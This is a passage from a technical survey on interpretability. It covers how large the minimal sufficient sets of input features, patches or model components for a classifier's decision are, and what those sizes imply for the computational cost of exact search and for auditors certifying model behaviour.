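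The ranking by set size is less reliable because it changes with the fill. With grey instead of blur, the average set for Swin-T, one of the ordinary transformers, shrank from 8.0 patches to 7.0. The sets of the three other networks tested grew, from 7.3 to 7.7 for ResNet50, from 6.1 to 7.0 for ConvNeXt, and from 5.5 to 6.3 for the distilled transformer LeViT. Swin-T needed the most patches with blur, but fewer than ResNet50 with grey. The claim that ordinary transformers need larger sets than convolutional networks therefore depends partly on the blur. The difference in how gradually confidence falls remained with grey, but was much smaller.

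### Enough confidence, but not the top class

Kelly and colleagues object to the confidence threshold in these patch studies. A set of patches can keep most of the network's original confidence in a class even when the network ranks another class higher, and then it isn't clear that the decision has been preserved. They add that any combination of patches would pass if the threshold were low enough.

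Both studies used a 90% threshold, so the objection applies only to images that the network classified with low confidence. If the original class has a probability above 56%, a set that passes keeps it above 50%, and no other class can score higher. But if the original probability is 30%, a set can pass at 27% while another class has 40%. Kelly and colleagues prefer to require only that the class stay on top, but they acknowledge that this allows sets with very low confidence. A search could require both conditions, though the sets would be somewhat larger.

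They also object that a set from which no patch can be dropped may still contain many pixels that could be dropped, so it is irreducible only in patches. This is correct, but it applies to other units too. A set of sentences from which none can be dropped may still contain unnecessary words, which is a reason to state the unit.

### Several sets in one image

An image can contain several separate sets of pixels that are each enough to keep the network's decision. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 classifies as "racket". Two of the sufficient sets include part of the racket. A third shows part of the player's shorts, and the network is slightly more confident on it (0.25) than on the other two (about 0.23). Someone who saw only one of the racket sets would miss that the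 network also classifies part of the shorts as "racket".

The number of sets per image depends on how much the sets may overlap. Shitole and colleagues found an average of 1.9 sets per image when the sets could share no patches, and 4.5 when they could share one. Jiang and colleagues report about seven for a similar network, and appear to have allowed an overlap of up to half. The figure of 1.9 is doubtful. Shitole and colleagues report that two is the most common number of disjoint sets, but another of their tables lists only one set for 79% of the images, which would put the average nearer 1.2.

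*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, a 2026 paper that uses ReX, found no image in its medical datasets with more than one set.

Seeing several sets seems to help people predict a classifier's behaviour. Shitole and colleagues showed 60 students two partly hidden versions of an image and asked which one the network would classify with more confidence. Students with a diagram of up to three sufficient sets, which also showed how the confidence fell as patches disappeared, got 8.6 of ten questions right. Those with a heat map got 5.3 or 5.4, close to the five expected from guessing. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores were significantly lower with the sets alone than with the full diagram.

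### Minimal sufficient views

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, count disjoint sets made of segments. They call them minimal sufficient views and find them as follows:

1. Divide the image into 16 segments of similar neighbouring pixels, and replace the one whose loss changes the score least with the average of the training data.
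2. Divide what is left into 16 new segments, which are now smaller, and repeat until removing any segment would change the top class. The remaining pixels are the first view.
3. Hide that view and repeat on the rest of the image until it no longer gets the original class.

In the cat examples, ResNet-101 had three to six views per picture, such as an ear, the stripes on the body, or an eye with part of the face. If an image has $q$ disjoint sufficient sets, the smallest covers at most $1/q$ of it, so a picture with six views has a sufficient set of at most a sixth of its pixels.

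The method finds more views when it uses more segments. With four segments at each step instead of 16, it has to remove about a quarter of the remaining image at a time, so it stops earlier and leaves larger views. With 32 segments it finds more views than with 16, but takes about 42 seconds per image, compared with half a second with four.

Kawano and colleagues' main claim is that predictions with more views are more accurate. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, ResNet-101 was right 53.8% of the time when its prediction had one view, 80.8% with two and 93.7% with ten or more. Across many networks, the average number of views on 1,000 images had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, higher than the correlation for average confidence. The method doesn't need correct labels, so they suggest using it to choose between models when there are none.

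They suggest that having several views is one reason networks perform well, but the correlation could also arise because typical pictures are easier to classify and contain more evidence. Among the images that ResNet-101 classified as "pizza", those with more than five views mostly showed ordinary pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with one view included plain pizzas and things that weren't pizza.

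Training could explain both results in the comparison between networks. Jiang and colleagues found more sets in the versions of ResNet50 trained with more varied and distorted images, which were also more accurate. Such training may separately help a network cope with hidden segments. Nest-T, a transformer, was an exception to the pattern. It had only 7.2 sets per image, hardly more than VGG19's 6.9, although it was more accurate (81.5% against 74.5%). This suggests that the correlation may not carry over to patches, but it doesn't refute the correlation for segments, because the methods differ.

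### Counting parts of the model instead of the input

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) asks how many of a language model's internal components are enough to produce a token. Each component is either a neuron in a feed-forward layer or a channel of an attention head, the part of a transformer that brings in information from other positions. The main model has the GPT-2 small architecture, with 46,080 components.

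The test keeps a few components at the position where the model makes its prediction and sets all the others there to zero. The kept components then recompute their values from what remains, and the set is sufficient if the model still ranks the same token first. To find such a set, Oskin starts with components whose removal changes the prediction, adds the ones that supply their input until the model ranks the original token first again, and then removes every component the set doesn't need.

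Out of 150 predictions, 12% stayed the same with no components kept, so Oskin excludes them. The search found a set for 115 of the others, which implies that it failed on about 17, or roughly one in eight. The median set had eight components, less than 0.02% of the total. Eight random components never reproduced the token in the 115 cases, and the eight with the largest direct contribution to the token reproduced it in only 7% of them. When the search failed, it had added 489 components on average without recovering the token, so keeping more components isn't enough to pass the test.

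Oskin also applied the method to twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to seven billion parameters. The sets contained two to 16 components, and the largest models had among the smallest sets. These models are far smaller than today's strongest, and the search already exceeds its budget on some predictions in a 24-layer model.

Component sets have several of the same problems as input sets. Their sizes are upper bounds from a heuristic search, and a prediction can have more than one set. When Oskin started the search from random components, it usually found another set of similar size, and in a fifth of cases the two sets shared no components. Missing components can also be replaced with values other than zero. In a separate search, replacing them with an estimate of the signal that each layer normally passes on gave a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when using zeros.

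The rule for counting matters even more than the fill. Some components raise the predicted token's score and others lower it, and most of these effects cancel out. For the same predictions in the same model, 53 components account for 90% of the net effect, but it takes 23,971 to account for 90% of the total when every effect counts as positive. Neither figure is the size of a sufficient set.

### Few components can depend on many tokens

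A small internal set doesn't imply a small sufficient set of input tokens. Oskin removes components only at the last position, and the whole model runs normally at all the others. An attention channel in the set can still combine information from thousands of earlier tokens, which the full network has already processed. In one example from the main model, the earlier text reaches the prediction only through seven attention channels. The result shows how few components must be active at the last position, but not how much text they depend on.

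A single component can be enough to keep a decision even when the decision depends on much of the input. For example, if a network computes the majority of 21 bits by adding them up in one neuron, keeping that neuron's value keeps the output. The internal set then has one member, but when all the bits are 1, a worst-case sufficient set of the input has at least 11 bits.

The internal set can also be larger than the input set. If one word in a review determines the rating, but the network represents that word across thousands of neurons, the input set has one feature and the internal set may have thousands.

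## What the measured sizes mean for exact search

An exact search finds a smallest sufficient set and proves that no smaller one exists. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, phrase the task as a yes-or-no question of whether a given model and input have a sufficient set of at most $k$ features. The size of the smallest set is the first $k$, counting up from 0, for which the answer is yes.

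A small $k$ may keep the search feasible even when the input has many features. Arenas and colleagues recommend studying the computation required as a function of $k$ because "explanations might reasonably be expected to be very small in practice". They left the question open for probabilistic sufficiency in decision trees.

### How the cost can grow

Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference between two kinds of growth with problems about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. One problem is to find $k$ nodes that touch every edge. At least one end of every edge must be chosen, so a program can pick an untouched edge, try each end in turn, and repeat this at most $k$ times. The running time is about $2^k$ times the size of the graph. The other problem is to find $k$ nodes that are all joined to each other. No known method for this keeps $k$ out of the exponent of $n$,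 and most experts believe none exists.

| Cost | $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ | $n = 2{,}000$, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^k \cdot n$ | about 1 million | about 2 million |
| $n^k$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{33}$ |

A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $c$ is a constant and $f$ can be any computable function. A proof that a problem is "W[1]-hard" or "W[2]-hard" in $k$ rules out every such algorithm, under a standard assumption much like P ≠ NP. It doesn't rule out a running time of $n^k$, which may be acceptable when $k$ is two or three, or methods that are fast on most real inputs. A stronger result, that the problem is hard even when $k$ is a fixed number, rules out $n^k$ as well.

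Fixed-parameter tractability would also be of limited use for large sets. With $k = 100$, even $2^k$ is about $10^{30}$.

### Results for neural networks

For networks of ReLU units, Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under worst-case sufficiency, a class believed to be harder than NP. Even checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete, and so intractable in general. They also study how difficulty depends on $k$, but for the different question of whether changing at most $k$ features can flip the decision. Their result suggests that this is harder to answer for deeper networks. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) uses $k$ for the size of a sufficient set, but assumes the model is known only through a table of inputs and decisions, so its results hold whether or not the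 model is a network. It shows that finding a smallest set that fits the table is W[2]-hard in $k$, and that brute force takes time proportional to about $n^k$. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) covers trees, rule lists and decision diagrams, but not neural networks. Under worst-case sufficiency, the question is W[1]-hard in $k$ for a single decision tree, and coNP-hard for a forest of trees even when $k$ is constant.

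The tree and the forest differ because a program can quickly check whether a set is sufficient on one tree but not on a forest. Networks resemble forests here, as the case $k = 0$ shows. The empty set is sufficient in the worst case exactly when the model gives the same output for every possible input. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the 2024 paper, bases many of its hardness proofs on the question of whether a model does this. Barceló and colleagues show that a network can imitate any logical circuit, so answering that question for networks would also settle whether an arbitrary logical formula can ever be true, a famously hard problem. In the strict worst case, a small $k$ therefore does not guarantee a feasible search, and not even an $n^k$ method exists unless P = NP.

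Under baseline sufficiency, a small $k$ helps, because testing all sets of up to $k$ features takes roughly $n^k$ runs of the model. But we can't expect a running time of $f(k) \cdot n^c$ in general, even for very simple networks. One such network has a hidden unit for each of several groups of features, and each unit is active only if every feature in its group is 0. The network outputs 1 when no hidden unit is active. At an input of all 1s with a baseline of all 0s, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every group. Finding $k$ features that do this is the hitting set problem, which is W[2]-hard in $k$.

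*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that even approximating the smallest set is hard for baseline and probabilistic sufficiency. It is NP-hard to guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon > 0$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 features, that factor is about 500. These results concern the hardest networks, and trained ones may be much easier.

### From sizes to model runs

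The table counts the candidate sets of exactly the stated size and gives the time to test them all at 1,000 model runs per second, with one run per set. The 34-word row comes from BERT, which *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* tested on film reviews. The sets found by backward selection contained 22.6% of the text on average, and 97.9% of them kept the decision when a placeholder replaced the other words.

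| Set | Source of the size | Candidate sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 sentences | illustrative | 19,600 | 20 seconds |
| 4 of 49 patches | illustrative | 211,876 | 3.5 minutes |
| 6 of 49 patches | measured average for several image classifiers | 13,983,816 | 3.9 hours |
| 6 of 150 words | measured share for beer reviews (3.9%), assumed length | $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 165 days |
| 3 of 7,000 tokens | illustrative | $5.7 \times 10^{10}$ | 1.8 years |
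| 34 of 150 words | measured share for BERT, assumed length | $6 \times 10^{33}$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ years |
| 24 of 1,024 pixels | measured average for ResNet20 | $2 \times 10^{48}$ | $7 \times 10^{37}$ years |
| 51 of 1,024 pixels | 5% share that Carter and colleagues chose for their tests | $6 \times 10^{86}$ | $2 \times 10^{76}$ years |

A thousand runs per second is realistic for a small classifier on one graphics processor but very optimistic for a large language model. At a commercial price of one dollar per million input tokens, the search over sets of three tokens would cost about 400 million dollars if placeholders fill the gaps, so that each test still sends 7,000 tokens. It would cost about 170,000 dollars if each test sends only the three tokens.

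The measured sizes are upper bounds, so an exact search could take much less time. If three words were enough for the 150-word review, a search in order of size would test at most 562,626 sets and finish within ten minutes. Proving that a known six-word set is the smallest also takes less time than the table indicates, because the search only has to rule out sets of five words or fewer. Testing all of these, about 612 million sets, would take a week.

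Limiting the shape of the set leaves an exact search with fewer candidates to test. The minimal context length, for example, is measured only over unbroken runs of text that end at the prediction. There is one run for each length, so an exact search over a 7,000-token text tests at most 7,000 runs. Allowing any unbroken passage raises this to about 24.5 million candidates, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 635 million upright rectangles. These searches find a smallest passage or rectangle, but a smaller scattered set may still exist. Searching over sentences or patches instead of single tokens or pixels is a similar compromise.

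### Whether the size stays fixed as inputs grow

An algorithm whose running time grows as $n^k$ is polynomial only if $k$, the size of the smallest set, stays fixed as $n$ grows. If the smallest set is instead a constant share of the input, the number of candidate sets grows exponentially. At a share of 2%, it doubles with about every seven features added. Even a running time of $2^k \cdot n$ would then be exponential in $n$, although the factor $2^k$ would double only with every 50 features added.

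For images, the evidence suggests that $k$ grows in proportion to the input size, or faster. The average set had about 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and about 8,170 on ImageNet, though the two cases differed in more than resolution. A fixed $k$ would be surprising, since a sharper photograph of the same dog has more pixels on its muzzle. With $k = 8{,}170$, $2^k$ has about 2,460 digits.

Exact search is more promising for text than for images. Vakilian and colleagues found that the last 96 tokens usually suffice in texts of up to 7,000 tokens, and they cite earlier work where only a small fraction of tokens benefited from more than 2,000 tokens of context. An extra sentence in a long report rarely adds anything that the next word depends on, whereas increasing an image's resolution spreads the same evidence over more pixels.

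However, long windows are more common in the longer documents. The number of predictions that need a window of length $\ell$ falls roughly as $\ell^{-2}$ to $\ell^{-2.5}$ in the short documents, but only as $\ell^{-1.5}$ to $\ell^{-2}$ in the long ones. If the slowest decline, $\ell^{-1.5}$, continued in still longer texts, the average window would grow roughly with the square root of the text's length, even though the typical window stayed short. The two groups also contain different kinds of writing, so length may not be the cause. A long window can also contain a very small sufficient set, so these figures don't show whether $k$ grows.

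No similar measurement seems to exist for whole answers. The sufficient set for a summary of a report probably grows with the report's length, but the set for a yes-or-no question about one fact in the report probably stays about the same size.

### Small under which definition

Most of the small sizes come from tests that use a fixed fill or random draws, while much of the theory of exact search concerns the worst case. Under worst-case sufficiency, the smallest average for an MNIST network was 101 of 784 pixels, even though the other pixels could change by only 5%. There are about $10^{129}$ sets of that size, and checking each one takes a verifier query rather than a single run of the network. A small set found with a grey fill is therefore not evidence that a worst-case search would finish.

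The self-explaining networks in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* show how much the definition can matter on a single task, MNIST. The table compares three ways of replacing the other pixels during training, and its last column gives the number of possible pixel sets of each size.

| Replacement for the other pixels | Average set | Sets that passed the matching test | Candidate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
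| Random values | 0.65% (5 pixels) | 99.1% | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Most damaging values found within 12% of the original | 1.42% (11 pixels) | 99.3% | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Zeros | 23.69% (186 pixels) | 96.5% | $10^{185}$ |

The order is unexpected, since one fixed fill seems like the easiest test. The paper suggests that zeros push the network further from its usual inputs than the other replacements do. Also, each pixel in the second row can change by only 12% of the brightness scale, so the digit stays visible and it makes sense that few pixels have to stay fixed. That test's 99.3% doesn't prove worst-case sufficiency, because the adversarial attack it used can miss a damaging change.

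Sets found under one definition may fail the test for another. On an ordinary MNIST network, backward selection returned 2.35% of the pixels on average. These sets passed the attack test 98.1% of the time and the random test 90.7% of the time, but passed the test with zeros only 46.1% of the time. Anchors had nearly four times as many pixels and passed the test with zeros only 16.1% of the time. A measured size therefore helps predict how much computation a search will need only if the search uses the same fill and the same test.

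### The price of one check

The times in the table of candidate sets apply directly only when the test is for baseline sufficiency, where each check takes one run, and the model always gives the same output for the same input.

Under probabilistic sufficiency, an exact check means counting how many ways of filling in the free features keep the decision. Barceló and colleagues prove that this counting is intractable in general, even for a linear model with no hidden layers. Random samples can still estimate the probability to within a chosen margin, but a search over billions of sets needs more samples per set, or some sets will pass by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,600 samples are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.02 with 99% confidence. For the same confidence about all 14 billion six-word sets at once, the bound gives about 36,000 samples per set, and the search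 would take about 16,000 years at 1,000 runs per second. A method that drops unpromising sets early, as Anchors does, would need far fewer samples.

In the worst case, the check is a hard search, and a small $k$ may make it harder. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study how the time needed to verify a ReLU network depends on its number of inputs, $d$. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one, so a verifier can check the regions one by one. With $\ell$ layers and at most $m$ units in each hidden layer, there are up to about $m^{(\ell-1)d}$ regions. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, any algorithm that works for all networks has a worst-case running time with $d$ in the exponent, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a common conjecture about how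 hard logical problems are).

When a verifier checks a sufficient set of $k$ features, the other $n-k$ features are free, so it has $d = n-k$ dimensions to search, and smaller sets leave more. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the bound on the number of regions is about $10^9$ for three free features and $10^{30}$ for ten. The verifiers behind the MNIST results handled hundreds of free pixels because they can rule out many regions at once, especially when each pixel can change only a little. But even at one second per check, testing all sets of four patches out of 49 would take two and a half days, compared with three and a half minutes at one millisecond per check.

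An exact search doesn't have to test every set separately. For their tables of examples, Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider give a method similar to the search for nodes that touch every edge. It picks an example with a different decision from the input's and finds the features on which the two differ. The set must contain at least one of these features, so the method tries each in turn. After each choice, it picks another example that the chosen features don't yet exclude and repeats the process, until it has chosen $k$ features. If every example with a different decision differs from the input on at most $\delta$ features, there are at most $\delta^k$ branches. With $\delta = 5$ and $k = 6$, that is 15,625, regardless of $n$.

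The same idea would work for a network if small groups of features could always flip the decision and a verifier could find those groups. A small $k$ would then help a great deal. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that $\delta$ tends to be surprisingly small in real datasets. But two photographs usually differ in nearly every pixel, and flipping a decision by changing each pixel only slightly can take hundreds of pixels. The size of the smallest decision-flipping sets may matter as much for exact search as the size of the sufficient sets, but far fewer studies have measured it.

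### Greedy search doesn't need a small set

Greedy methods find irreducible sets without using $k$, so if someone needs only an irreducible set, it makes no difference whether decisions tend to have small sufficient sets. Backward selection on a 150-word review takes 11,325 runs, or 11 seconds at the rate used above, whether the final set has three words or 80. For worst-case sufficiency, trying to free each feature once gives an irreducible set in $n$ verifier queries.

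This objection is mostly right, but it doesn't hold for every definition. Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, when the free features follow the frequencies in a finite dataset, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an irreducible probabilistic set for a single input to a neural network or a forest of trees, unless P = NP. Greedy methods still return sets in this setting, but the sets aren't guaranteed to be irreducible.

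For sets that must work for every input, greedy search does even better than claimed in the objection. Call a set of features *globally sufficient* if, for every input, their values determine the decision whatever values the other features take. If two sets $S$ and $T$ are both globally sufficient, so is their overlap. Take two inputs that agree on the overlap, and build a third that matches the first on $S$ and the second on $T$. The third gets the same decision as each of the others, so those two also get the same decision. There is therefore only one irreducible set, and a greedy search that finds it has found the smallest. However, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a set is globally sufficient is coNP-hard even for linear models. For an image classifier, the smallest globally sufficient set probably contains nearly every pixel, because almost any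 pixel can matter in some picture.

For a single input, an irreducible set can be far larger than the smallest sufficient set, and only an exact search or a matching lower bound can rule this out. Under baseline sufficiency, one run of the model confirms that a set is sufficient. In general, there is no such short proof that no smaller set is sufficient, and brute force has to test every smaller set to show it.

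### When an overseer needs the certificate

Someone who oversees a model's decisions, such as a bank auditor, often doesn't need proof that a sufficient set is the smallest. If a lending model still rejects an application when only the postcode keeps its value, the auditor has found a problem, whether or not another set is equally small. Finding out whether a particular feature is indispensable doesn't require an exact search either. Under the worst-case definition of sufficiency, the applicant's age is in every sufficient set exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient, which can be tested with one check.

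The proof is necessary when a rule forbids any small set from being enough. Suppose a hospital requires that a model's recommendation never rest on fewer than three sentences of a patient's file. A greedy search that returns eight sentences doesn't show that the model complies, because a single sentence might also be enough. For a file of 50 sentences, testing the empty set, every sentence and every pair takes 1,276 runs. For 200 sentences, it takes 20,101. Even if the model's outputs vary and each test needs 320 runs, the 50-sentence file takes about 408,000 runs, or about seven minutes at 1,000 runs per second.

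The computation required depends on the number in the rule, not on the size of the model's smallest set. The overseer can therefore choose a limit that is practical to test, even if most decisions need hundreds of features. Using explanation size as a parameter in this way is better than hoping that smallest sets are always tiny. The method still needs a check that takes little compute, so it suits baseline sufficiency with coarse units much better than worst-case sufficiency with pixels.

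A certificate is also useful when whoever supplies the explanation has a reason to hide something. If a lender's model computes "$x_1$, or all of $x_2$ to $x_n$", the lender could report the long list of harmless features and omit that $x_1$, perhaps the applicant's nationality, is enough alone. The long list passes the test of removing one feature at a time. Testing each feature by itself would expose the omission in $n$ runs, but exposing a hidden combination of five features among 150 could take hundreds of millions of runs.

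Any such certificate covers only one input, one choice of unit and one way of filling in the rest. For example, the hospital's test with deleted sentences doesn't show what would happen if those sentences were instead replaced with sentences from another patient's file.

For worst-case sufficiency, an overseer can sometimes verify a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set without an exact search. If someone presents ten groups of features that don't overlap, and a change to each group that flips the decision by itself, then every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each group, so it has at least ten features. The overseer can check this by running the model on the original input and the ten changed inputs, without trusting whoever found the groups. Like the bound from single features and pairs, this one can be far below the true minimum.
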